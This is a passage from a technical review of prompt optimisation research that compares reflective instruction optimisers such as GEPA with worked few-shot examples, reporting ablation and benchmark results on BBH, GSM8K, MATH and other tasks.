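All six main tasks come from outside BBH. HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from several documents, and HoVer tests whether a system can find documents relevant to a claim. IFBench tests whether answers meet precise requirements, and PUPA tests whether a system can use an outside model without revealing private information. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math contain math problems. Some of the systems make several model calls per question, each with its own prompt.

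The table gives scores in per cent.

| Task | GPT-4.1 mini: start | MIPROv2, instructions only | MIPROv2, joint | GEPA | Qwen3 8B: start | MIPROv2, joint | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 | 42.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 51.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 35.3 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| IFBench | 47.8 | 52.0 | 49.2 | 52.7 | 36.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| PUPA | 78.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 94.5 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
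| AIME-2025 | 49.3 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 59.3 | 27.3 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 61.0 | 61.8 | 64.1 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 53.0 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 65.2 | 45.2 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat joint MIPROv2 on every task with both models, by about 7 points on average. But they differ in how they search as well as in whether they use examples, so we can't conclude from the margin that instructions are better than examples. GEPA might have scored higher still with examples, but Agrawal and colleagues didn't test that.

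The two MIPROv2 columns for GPT-4.1 mini are more informative because they share an optimiser. Adding examples raised the HotpotQA score by 20 points and lowered the PUPA score by 8.5. Over the five tasks other than HotpotQA, instructions alone averaged 61.0 per cent and instructions with examples averaged 58.8. The value of examples therefore depended on the task, whereas on BBH they helped almost everywhere.

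Agrawal and colleagues attribute their result to GEPA's design and to newer models that are better at following instructions and criticising mistakes. They repeated Wan and colleagues' comparison of validation and test scores and found that GEPA's instructions had the smaller generalisation gap. They also report that GEPA's prompts are up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's and contain mostly rules rather than embedded examples. The prompt they print for HotpotQA consists mainly of advice on writing a second search query, but it also suggests the query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", which looks like a remnant of a particular question.

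### Reflection with reasoning models

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (October 2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested GEPA on two reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the revisions. Each search started from a one-line instruction, and the team compared the result with that instruction and with a longer human-written prompt. The table gives the scores on 500 HotpotQA questions and 250 competition problems from MATH-500. The HotpotQA score measures word overlap with the answer key, and the MATH-500 score is the percentage of correct answers.

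| Model | Benchmark | One-line instruction | GEPA | Hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | HotpotQA | 81.5 | 80.9 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | HotpotQA | 82.2 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | MATH-500 | 85.2 | 90.8 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | MATH-500 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.8 |

When Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA on HotpotQA with Qwen, it found nothing better than the one-line instruction and returned it unchanged. They put all the paragraphs in the prompt, so there were no search queries to improve. GEPA's 31-point gain on the same benchmark with GPT-4.1 mini came from a set-up in which the system had to search for its documents.

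GEPA's gains on MATH-500 were statistically significant with both models. With DeepSeek, they came largely from changes in answer format. The optimised prompt specified exact values instead of decimals, a format for multiple-choice answers, and output of only the boxed result. With Qwen, the gain seems to include problems that the model would otherwise have got wrong. Qwen solved 22 problems only with GEPA's prompt and 3 only with the one-line instruction.

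These were single searches, so another run could find a better or worse prompt. The starting prompt also mattered, as GEPA found no improvement in a pilot that began with a carefully hand-tuned one. The experiment included no prompts with worked examples, so it can't show whether reasoning models do better with instructions than with examples.

### How much the reflection contributes

GEPA's designers credit its success to reflection on detailed feedback. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, tested this by varying the reflecting model's input while keeping a GEPA-like search fixed. Qwen3.5-9B, with its reasoning mode off, answered the questions and rewrote the prompts. Zhou and Cheng compared nine strategies on five benchmarks, none from BBH.

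Showing only failures gave the largest average gain, 8.0 points, compared with 1.4 for rewriting the prompt without showing any questions. Nearly all of that difference came from LiveBench-Math, where the failures-only strategy raised accuracy from 34.0 to 67.7 per cent. On the other four benchmarks it gained an average of 1.5 points. Another strategy, which also showed no questions during rewriting but tested revisions on a few questions before accepting them, gained 2.5 points on those four. Showing mistakes can therefore help a lot on one task and hardly at all on others, much as Melcer and colleagues found when they gave the critic wrong answers.

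The choice of the final prompt also limits what reflection can achieve. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) compared runs on five benchmarks with two models. Reflection produced most of the direct gains in validation accuracy, but validation scores only weakly predicted test scores. A second paper by Zhou and Cheng (2026), *Explore More, Validate Less*, separates revising prompts from selecting the final one. Its method first builds a pool of 100 prompts, testing each revision on only a few questions, then scores 20 of them on the full validation set. Variants of this method beat GEPA, which scored 30 prompts in full, in 7 of 10 combinations of model and benchmark.

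*AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) changes at most one of the three questions behind each revision, choosing one that matches a known weakness of the prompt. With the same budget, this gave higher average validation scores than GEPA's default on six benchmarks.

Searches with the same budget can still try very different numbers of prompt revisions. In GEPA runs limited to 1,000 scored answers, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) counted 38 to 45 reflection calls per run with 16 validation questions and 3 to 5 with 256. A larger validation set makes each score more reliable but leaves fewer revisions to choose from. Wan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring every method's budget in complete passes over the same search questions.

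### General rules or remembered questions

Researchers also disagree about whether GEPA learns general rules or memorizes details of its training questions. *p1* (2026) reports that GEPA performed about as well as the unoptimised model on mixed sets of mathematics problems, though it did well on IFBench, and concludes that "GEPA memorizes". *P^2O* (2026) argues against this for its own use of GEPA. There, fewer than 300 of 1,980 hard mathematics problems typically entered the feedback, and GEPA kept a revision only if it also improved accuracy on separate problems. Memorized answers couldn't explain gains on problems that GEPA never saw.

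Both can be right, because the outcome depends on the task. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a GEPA prompt for command-line tasks that grew from 5 lines to 195. The prompt included lessons named after particular tasks, with exact file paths and error messages. Such details help only if the same tasks return. Some optimisers now explicitly ask for examples. *SAGE* (2026) instructs its rewriting model to include brief worked examples for unusual cases, so its "instructions" are partly few-shot prompts by design.

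### Why the experiments disagree

Newer models are one possible explanation, and Wan and colleagues' data give it some support. Adding optimised examples to ProTeGi's instruction gained 9.2 points with PaLM 2 but only 4.1 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the strongest model they tested. Strong models leave less room for any prompt to help. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that scored 97.4 per cent on a science quiz with a few examples and did worse after an optimiser also rewrote the instruction. However, examples alone still beat instructions alone with Gemini 1.5 Flash, so better models don't explain the whole reversal.

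The tasks probably matter more. BBH questions are short and closely resemble others in the same set, so an example can supply a pattern that fits the next question almost word for word. GEPA's tasks vary more, and an example of a complete system run can be very long. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) directly compares its reflective instructions with ExpeL, a method that retrieves past successes as examples and adds learned advice, on agent tasks with gpt-oss-120B as the acting model. On simulated household chores, where objects turn up in predictable places, GEPA-Curator scored 91.8 per cent and ExpeL 90.6. On AppWorld, which requires varied sequences of software commands, GEPA-Curator scored 58.7 per cent and ExpeL 14.8. These results come from the paper that proposes GEPA-Curator, so they aren't independent, but they fit the idea that examples work best when tasks repeat.

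GEPA may also do better on its own tasks because their feedback is richer. A checker for IFBench can identify the requirement an answer missed. On a pronoun question, the program can report only that the right answer was "ambiguous", so a reflecting model has to guess why. Zhou and Cheng's results suggest that feedback doesn't help reliably even on tasks where it could be informative.

Prompt length is a disadvantage of examples when each one is long, but three BBH examples take up little space. Reflective instructions can also be long. For Qwen on MATH-500, GEPA's prompt raised the average input from about 163 tokens to 1,414. The model wrote less, but total tokens per answer still rose by 63 per cent. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that GEPA's final prompts were often about twice as long as the initial ones. On a financial labelling task, *SAGE* reports that its prompt grew to about 12,000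 tokens of increasingly specific rules and then did poorly on the test.

Extra text may do less harm on ordering puzzles than on mathematics. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) compared prompt edits across several optimisers and models. Edits that made prompts more complex were associated with worse results on mathematics and on questions that combine several facts, while step-by-step edits were associated with better results on logical and sequential reasoning. The analysis is observational, so the edits may not have caused the differences.

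The most direct evidence on BBH comes from *PrefPO*, which ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and a new optimiser based on pairwise preferences on nine BBH tasks, ten times each. Of the three, MIPROv2 was best on three tasks, GEPA on two and the new optimiser on four. The new optimiser had the highest average of any method, 87.5 per cent, and MIPROv2 averaged 87.3. MIPROv2 scored 90.2 per cent on the seven-object puzzles and 77.6 on disambiguation. GEPA consistently outscored MIPROv2 on the six tasks its designers used, but that lead did not carry over to BBH.

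## Ablation experiments on what worked examples contribute

A worked example signals that the model should reason before answering, demonstrates a method, gives the correct answer to one question, and shows how to state that answer. Scores for whole prompts can't separate the effects of these parts, so researchers run ablation experiments, in which they corrupt one part, leave the others intact, and measure how much accuracy falls.

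The size of the accuracy loss in an ablation indicates what an instruction must supply to replace the examples. One sentence about the form of the answer may be enough if the examples help only by showing that form, but if they help by demonstrating a method, the instruction has to describe it. OPRO's winning instructions for the ordering puzzles did not describe the method.

### Invalid reasoning on arithmetic problems

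Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the reasoning in hand-written examples so that it no longer justified the answer. Their main tests used text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K questions, with lightly edited versions of the eight examples by Wei and colleagues.

One example asks how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42 and they eat 35. The valid reasoning adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, which is not in the question, to get 39. It still reaches the right answer, reasons about Leah's chocolates, and builds each step on the one before.

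Wang and colleagues suspected that this relevance and order accounted for most of the examples' benefit, so they also disrupted each of them. In one set of examples they shuffled the parts of the valid reasoning, so that some steps used numbers that only later steps derived. In another they kept the question about chocolates but followed it with reasoning about a woman who is growing her hair to donate it. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in per cent for four models.

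| Scorer model | Answers only | Valid reasoning | Invalid reasoning | Shuffled reasoning | Reasoning about another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 23.1 | 11.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 31.0 | 16.2 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

With text-davinci-002, examples with valid reasoning raised the score by 33.1 points over examples that gave only answers. Examples with invalid reasoning raised it by 24.1 points, or 73 per cent as much. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining facts, the invalid examples produced 76 per cent of the gain from valid ones. The abstract gives a higher figure, "over 80-90%", because it compares total scores, which include the points the model earns with answer-only examples.

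The remaining loss is too large to put down to chance. On 196 of the 800 GSM8K questions, text-davinci-002 was right with only one of the two prompts. That was the prompt with valid reasoning on 134 questions and the one with invalid reasoning on 62, a split that chance would almost never produce. Wang and colleagues nevertheless cite the 62 as evidence that validity has no strong connection with accuracy.

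Making the examples' reasoning irrelevant or out of order did far more harm. When the examples reasoned about a different problem, text-davinci-002 scored lower than it did with examples that gave only answers. Wang and colleagues read 20 of its outputs under that prompt, and in 15 the model's reasoning strayed from the question. The examples in that prompt also ended in wrong answers, such as 21 chocolates instead of 39, which may have lowered the score further.

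Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google trained on step-by-step solutions to arithmetic problems, among other tasks. It scored about 64 per cent whatever kind of reasoning the examples contained, even reasoning about hair, and 21.8 per cent when they gave only answers. The examples only had to signal that the model should reason before answering, and an instruction as short as "Let's think step by step" can do that. Results across the models suggest that the content of the examples matters less the more a model has already learned about a task.

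*Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) complicates the finding about relevance. It tested prompts whose examples came from unrelated tasks, such as coin flips, and some scored nearly as well as normal examples and significantly better than a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt. The difference is probably that the reasoning in an example taken whole from another task still fits that example's question, so the model can learn to reason in steps about the question it is given, whereas the examples about hair demonstrated ignoring the question.

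### Invalid examples on BIG-Bench Hard

Critics objected that these results covered only a few fairly easy tasks, so Schaeffer and colleagues ran a similar test on all the BBH tasks, using Codex. They wrote one invalid version of the three standard examples for each task and didn't tune it. In an example about dates, the invalid reasoning is that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, today is 11/12/2018. As in the chocolate problem, the final answer is still correct.

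Valid examples had the highest average accuracy, invalid examples were close behind, and answer-only prompts had the lowest. Schaeffer and colleagues chart these results without printing the accuracies, so the paper gives no exact figures for logical deduction or disambiguation, and no share of the gain to compare with Wang and colleagues' 73 per cent. The ranking of the three prompts also varied by task, so the average over 23 tasks can hide a few where valid reasoning matters a great deal.

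The invalid examples also kept some correct guidance. The one for true-or-false expressions correctly explains that brackets come first, followed by "not", "and" and "or" in that order, and only then claims that English doesn't permit multiple negatives. A model that ignored this claim and followed the stated rules would do well on this task.

While turning the standard hand-written prompts into invalid ones, Schaeffer and colleagues found the errors that three of them already contained. They vary in seriousness:

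- In multi-step arithmetic, the reasoning changes −41 to −61 without explanation and then multiplies it by −3 to get 123. The correct product of −61 and −3 is 183, while 123 is the product of −41 and −3, and the right answer.
- In navigation, a position that should be (0, 0) appears as (0, 7).
- In Web of Lies, the reasoning once misspells the name Vina as "Vine".

The slips are much smaller than the damage in the invalid examples, so if Codex is a guide, they probably cost little accuracy.

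Codex produced an answer under all three prompts on almost every task, so the gain from reasoning on BBH can't come mainly from Codex answering questions it would otherwise have left unanswered.

### Wrong steps on unfamiliar tasks

Wrong steps in the examples hurt GPT-3.5's accuracy much more when the examples had to teach it an unfamiliar procedure. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) inserted extra steps into the reasoning of three examples without changing their questions or answers. Some steps were true but irrelevant, such as a list of the oceans, and others were wrong, such as a base-10 sum during a base-9 addition. The table gives the accuracy of gpt-3.5-turbo in per cent, averaged over three amounts of noise.

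| Task | Clean examples | Irrelevant steps added | Wrong steps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 9 | 46.4 | 32.1 | 13.1 |
| Addition in base 11 | 23.9 | 14.5 | 8.1 |
| Turning commands into action sequences | 32.7 | 25.4 | 26.0 |
| Working out family relationships | 45.7 | 42.7 | 32.8 |

On base-9 problems, adding two wrong steps to the eight correct ones in each example halved accuracy to 23.2 per cent, and adding six cut it to 6.0 per cent.

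These results are compatible with those on GSM8K. Models of that period had been trained on a great deal of ordinary arithmetic and could solve a word problem without following a bad demonstration. Their training data probably contained much less base-9 addition, so they relied more on the steps in the prompt.

The family questions are the most similar of these tasks to ordering puzzles, because both require combining statements about how pairs of items relate. Irrelevant steps in the worked examples lowered scores on the family questions by only 3 points, while wrong steps lowered them by 13. If the same is true of ordering puzzles, their examples contribute more than a layout for the answer.

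### Answer format on maths problems

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested newer models and reached the stronger conclusion that worked examples in mathematics mainly serve to align the format of the output. In all their prompts, with or without examples, they told the model to reason step by step and typeset its final answer in a box. Their zero-shot prompt is therefore a hand-written instruction covering both reasoning and format.

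Common evaluation programs can score GSM8K answers wrongly because they take the last number in the output as the answer. A model given worked examples follows their format and ends with its answer. A model given only the instruction may box the right number and then add a remark that contains another one. In one case, the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the program recorded 12.

Cheng and colleagues changed the rule so that the program read the number in the box. The table shows the effect on the largest model they tested, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with and without instruction tuning. Figures are percentages of the 1,319 test questions.

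| Prompt and extraction rule | Instruction-tuned | Not instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Eight examples, last number | 95.75 | 90.52 |
| No examples, last number | 91.58 | 84.69 |
| No examples, boxed number | 95.83 | 90.27 |

The new rule recovered 56 correct answers for the instruction-tuned model, which erased the examples' advantage and put the zero-shot prompt ahead by one question. It is safer to call the two prompts equal, especially since this comparison corrected only the zero-shot score. When Cheng and colleagues later applied the new rule to every prompt, the prompt with eight examples mostly matched the zero-shot prompt or did slightly worse.

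A ceiling effect on an easy test doesn't fully explain the result. On MATH, where the instruction-tuned model got almost a fifth of the problems wrong, it scored 81.3 per cent with eight examples and 81.6 per cent without. The version without instruction tuning scored 5 points higher on MATH with examples than without.

In a second experiment, they masked more and more of each example with "xxx":

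- the question only;
- the question and the reasoning, leaving the closing phrase "So the answer is" and the number;
- the whole example.

Accuracy on GSM8K fell at each stage of masking and returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level once everything was masked. Even the closing phrase alone improved accuracy. But Cheng and colleagues scored these prompts with the old rule, which rewards ending on the right number. The experiment therefore shows more about how examples help a model satisfy a faulty scoring program than about how they affect its reasoning.

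In a third experiment, Cheng and colleagues corrupted only the answers in the examples, including their reasoning. They replaced half the words with "XXX", replaced all of them, or shuffled them into nonsense, using both the usual short solutions and longer ones from stronger models. In most cases accuracy barely changed, and the 72-billion-parameter model sometimes did slightly better with half the words replaced. These prompts appear to have been scored with the corrected rule, which would explain why wiping out the solutions lowered accuracy so little here and so much in the masking experiment.

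Cheng and colleagues infer that strong models largely ignore the examples, but some of their own data count against this. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters made 183 errors on GSM8K without examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 of the errors were on the same questions. The examples changed which questions it solved but barely changed how many. Any change to a prompt can have this effect, so the result doesn't prove that the model learned from the examples.

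Reasoning models can also follow examples too closely. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model that was given a problem about the digits 1 to 8 after an example that mentioned the same digits. It copied the example's trick of splitting the digits into two groups and overlooked a condition in the new problem.

### Whether format explains the gains on ordering puzzles and pronouns

These studies use "format" differently. Cheng and colleagues mean the form of the final answer, which determines whether a program can read it. Wang and colleagues mean the structure of the whole output, with ordered steps that stay on the question. An instruction can ask for both, so if examples supplied nothing else, a good instruction should be able to replace them.

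The evidence is strongest for maths problems and capable models, where an instruction alone works as well as the examples. Even there, examples don't reliably teach the form of an answer. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested 20 models on simple instructions about answer labels. Three examples raised accuracy in 15 of them, but the improvements were inconsistent and not statistically significant overall.

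The explanation fits ordering puzzles less well. With text-davinci-003, examples with reasoning beat examples with bare answers. Both kinds show how to state an answer, so answer format is unlikely to explain the gap. It is also unlikely to explain why Wan and colleagues' examples for tracking shuffled objects beat the best instruction, since the template asked for the same answer tags in both cases. Those examples showed a way of keeping track, much like the row with gaps in the hand-written logical deduction prompt. An instruction could describe such a row, but a search for instructions would have to discover it first.

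Cheng and colleagues tested one set of questions close to ordering puzzles, the analytical reasoning section of the LSAT, a law school entrance exam. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 31.8 per cent without examples and 15.6 per cent with them, which is below the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options. Cheng and colleagues report that the examples led models to produce repetitive or illogical text, so the result can't show how much a model that responds coherently learns from examples about ordering.

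On disambiguation, corrupting the reasoning in an example may not test the part that helps. The best examples that Wan and colleagues found for PaLM 2 contain almost no reasoning, so their value may lie in the labels. Schaeffer and colleagues' test included this task, but their invalid examples all kept the correct answers, so the test can't show how much the labels contribute. Chen and colleagues' results with invented examples, whose answers the model had guessed, suggest that the labels contribute little. A direct test would keep the sentences but label clear pronouns as ambiguous and ambiguous ones as clear.

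## Comparisons across models and kinds of task

Google had trained Flan-PaLM on step-by-step arithmetic, and the model scored about the same on GSM8K whatever reasoning its worked examples contained, while the scores of models without that training varied with the reasoning in the examples. If this holds generally, the choice between an instruction and worked examples should depend on what a model has already learned about the task. Several studies ran the same prompts on different models, so their results can be used to check this.

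### Older and newer models on maths problems

After Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring program that favoured few-shot prompts, they tested whether examples also improve reasoning. They compared the step-by-step instruction alone with prompts that added eight solved questions. They chose these questions in seven ways, for instance at random or by the number of steps in the solution.

Examples clearly helped three models: Llama 2 7B, Qwen-7B and Llama 3.2 1B. They didn't help Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B or most of the larger recent models, which did as well or better with the instruction alone. Size doesn't explain this pattern, since Llama 2 7B has more than four times as many parameters as Qwen2.5 1.5B, yet only the older model needed the examples. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have seen so much step-by-step reasoning in training that a demonstration adds nothing.

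Better examples didn't consistently beat the instruction alone. Cheng and colleagues replaced the standard solutions in the examples with ones by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, or by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger relative of the models they were testing. The new solutions usually beat the standard ones. They also beat the instruction alone in a few settings, such as when the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had six Qwen2.5-Max solutions on MATH.

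Cheng and colleagues also examined attention weights, which indicate how much each generated word draws on each part of the prompt. In Qwen2.5 7B the weights on the examples were low, which they take as a sign that the model ignores the examples. But accuracy is better evidence than attention weights, and the examples did change which questions Llama 3.1 8B got right.

### When examples lower accuracy

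Examples can also do harm. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K: Mathstral-7B, which was trained specifically for multi-step mathematics, and two general models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper calls Mathstral and Qwen "reasoning-specialized", but neither is like the later reasoning models, which write long reasoning with many checks and corrections.

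The few-shot prompts contained 1 to 16 examples, which the team sampled at random from the training set ten times. Some prompts used the dataset's human-written solutions. Others used correct solutions that the tested model had written, either freely or after "Let's think step by step". The table gives accuracy in per cent. For each kind of example, it shows the best result over all numbers of examples. For the dataset's solutions, this is also the best result over four combinations of format instruction and answer extraction.

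| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Examples with the dataset's solutions | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Examples the model wrote freely | 83.6 | 89.6 | 77.7 |
| Examples the model wrote after "Let's think step by step" | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Mathstral scored almost 10 points lower with the dataset's solutions as examples than with the question alone, even though the score with examples was the best of many settings, which favours the examples. With solutions in the model's own style, it scored almost as well as with the question alone. The drop therefore came mostly from the style of the human solutions, not from the presence of examples. Pushkin and colleagues describe a trade-off between guidance and distraction. An example shows how to reason,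 but it also pushes the model to imitate an unfamiliar style and answer format, so examples only distract a model that already reasons well.

Qwen's score fell much less. The paper's text gives Qwen's best score with the dataset's solutions as 83.4 per cent, 5 points below its score on the bare question, but the full results include a score of 87.6 per cent, 1 point below.

"Let's think step by step" raised Llama's accuracy by 14 points, compared with about 2 for the other two models. An instruction to reason first helps with mistakes like the one Llama made on a problem about how much water is in a mixture of two drinks after a spill. Llama began with "16 liters", calculated 15 along the way, and then returned to 16, while Mathstral worked through the problem and reached 15. The dataset's examples raised Llama's accuracy almost as much as the instruction, and examples that Llama had written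 after the same instruction raised it by 3 points more than the instruction did.

Extra examples taught Qwen to put the dataset's special marker before its final number, but slightly lowered its accuracy. When the program looked only for that marker, Qwen scored 3.0 per cent with one example and 81.1 per cent with sixteen, which would wrongly suggest that the examples made it much better at solving the problems. When a second request asked the model for its final number, the same solutions scored 86.9 per cent with one example and 84.5 per cent with sixteen.

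### The same model on BIG-Bench Hard

Examples did change Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on BBH. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) reports its accuracy with zero, one and three examples per task, after correction of errors in answer extraction. The researchers then trained the model on puzzles and repeated the measurement. The figures are percentages over the whole benchmark, each with a margin of about half a point.

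| Model | No examples | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.9 | 67.1 | 70.4 |
| The same model after ReSyn training | 75.2 | 71.9 | 73.2 |

Before training, three examples raised the model's BBH score by 4.5 points, whereas examples with GSM8K's own solutions slightly lowered its score on that dataset. Whether examples help the same model can therefore depend on the kind of task. School arithmetic is common in training data, but BBH's 23 tasks include unusual ones, such as reading the code for a geometric drawing, and a small model may not know a good procedure for them.

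ReSyn uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. He and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. After filtering, 418 programs remained, and they produced about 16,000 training puzzles. The model being trained received a reward when its answer had the required format and passed the program's check.

After training, the model scored highest without examples, almost 5 points above the original model's best score with three examples. Adding one example lowered its score by 3.3 points. He and colleagues suggest that copying a demonstration can work less well than reasoning in the model's own style, much as Pushkin and colleagues found with Mathstral. The training puzzles also had no worked examples, so the model had practised with the zero-shot prompt. This comparison isolates the effect of training better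 than most, because the model, tasks and prompts stayed the same.

According to He and colleagues, some of the largest gains were on logical deduction, temporal sequences and Web of Lies. Practice on similar problems may explain part of this. ReSyn's puzzle programs started from about 100 topic keywords, many of which Claude had proposed after seeing one question from each BBH task. The keywords include "Linear Ordering", "Sequence Arrangement" and "Position Tracking", which describe ordering puzzles well. None cover pronouns, because the team removed topics that a program can't check by rule. ReSyn can thus teach a model to solve ordering puzzles without examples in the prompt, but it has no obvious way to teach which pronouns are marked ambiguous in an answer key.

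### Where written reasoning helps

Before reasoning models became common, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked in *To CoT or not to CoT?* which kinds of problem benefit from chain of thought. They first searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers on the same model and dataset, which gave 1,218 comparisons. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other kinds of task, average accuracy rose only from 56.1 to 56.8 per cent.

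"To CoT or Not to CoT?" tested 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 datasets, and found that chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly on math and symbolic reasoning. On MMLU, as much as 95 per cent of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the text or in the model's answer.

Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if people can translate it into an agreed formal system, such as arithmetic or logic. Solving one has two stages. The planning stage turns the text into formal statements, and the execution stage works out the answer from them. To find out which stage benefits, the team had models write a plan as a short program or a set of logical formulas, and then finish in one of three ways:

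- state the answer immediately;
- work through the plan step by step;
- pass the plan to a separate program that solves it exactly.

For many models and datasets, writing a plan and then answering immediately gave little of the benefit of chain of thought. Working through the plan gave much more, and using a separate solver program usually worked best. Chain of thought mainly helps a model carry out steps and keep track of intermediate results, though less reliably than a solver.

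In their experiments, ten of the models answered questions from several datasets both with a step-by-step instruction alone and with worked examples that included reasoning. The table gives the ten models' average accuracy, rounded to the nearest per cent. ContextHub puts formal logic problems into everyday language, and the answers are "true", "false" or "neither".

| Questions | Number of examples | Instruction alone | With worked examples |
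|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| MATH | 4 | 46 | 46 |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 3 | 26 | 26 |
| ContextHub, reasoning from facts to a conclusion | 3 | 50 | 65 |
| ContextHub, reasoning from an outcome back to its cause | 3 | 49 | 49 |

On the mathematics sets, examples made no difference on average. Llama 3.1 70B did rise from 85.6 to 96.1 per cent on GSM8K, but the program had failed to read 10.5 per cent of the model's answers without examples and 0.1 per cent with them, which accounts for the gain.

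Examples raised scores on forward deduction by about 15 points, but the weakest models did not benefit. On the harder of the two deductive sets, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 50.0 to 82.6 per cent, while Llama 2 7B stayed at about 35 per cent. These results limit the conclusion that capable models no longer need examples, which rests mostly on mathematics. The examples may have demonstrated a method of deduction, or they may have shown when the answer key uses "neither", which would be similar to the problem with "ambiguous" in disambiguation.

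### What this predicts for ordering puzzles and pronouns

Ordering puzzles are symbolic in Sprague and colleagues' sense. "The white book is to the left of the gray one" can be written as an inequality between two positions, and a solver can find the only order that satisfies all the clues. Writing out the steps should therefore help a great deal, and examples should help further only if the model doesn't already have a good method for tracking positions.

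Pronoun questions have no agreed formal system, so written reasoning should help little. Any gain from a prompt is more likely to come from labels or answer format.

Sprague and colleagues' results partly support both predictions. On BBH as a whole, which they classify as symbolic, asking for reasoning raised the average score of the 14 models from 50 to 66 per cent. Their closest dataset to disambiguation is WinoGrande, where the model must decide which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The average score on it rose only from 72 to 74 per cent. However, WinoGrande has no "ambiguous" option, so it leaves out the hardest part of BBH's disambiguation task.

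Reasoning raised the average score on the analytical section of the LSAT only from 26 to 28 per cent, even though many of its questions resemble logical deduction tasks in asking for an arrangement of people or things under a list of rules. Guessing would score 20 per cent. Reasoning helps on symbolic problems if the model can carry out the steps correctly, and in 2024 most models couldn't do so on puzzles this long.

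Wan and colleagues' matched-budget results suggest that prompts can help with pronouns in ways other than eliciting reasoning. Optimised examples raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's disambiguation score by 35 points, far more than the gain from reasoning on WinoGrande.

### When a model reasons without being asked

A later study of all the BBH tasks seems to contradict Sprague and colleagues. Onawole, Dhukaram and Adeniyi compared five kinds of prompt on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with 100 questions from each of the 27 BBH sets. They then added versions of two of the prompts adapted to each task. Five of the results, in per cent, were:

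| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Role-play adapted to the task | 87.78 |
| Chain of thought | 87.63 |
| General role-play | 87.15 |
| Zero-shot | 84.85 |
| Few-shot | 80.70 |

In Onawole and colleagues' experiments, asking for a chain of thought gained less than 3 points over the plain zero-shot prompt. In Sprague and colleagues' experiments, it raised the same model's BBH score by 28 points, from 49.7 to 77.7 per cent. The gains differ because the comparison prompts differed. Sprague and colleagues told the model to answer immediately and checked that it did. Onawole and colleagues let it answer as it liked and found that it wrote step-by-step reasoning under every prompt, even when the prompt didn't ask for it.

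Written reasoning still mattered, but telling a model to produce it had become almost unnecessary. In 2022, a search for better instructions could raise scores considerably by finding words that made a model reason. If a model already reasons without being told to, a better instruction has to supply a method, a rule about the answer key or a clearer answer format.

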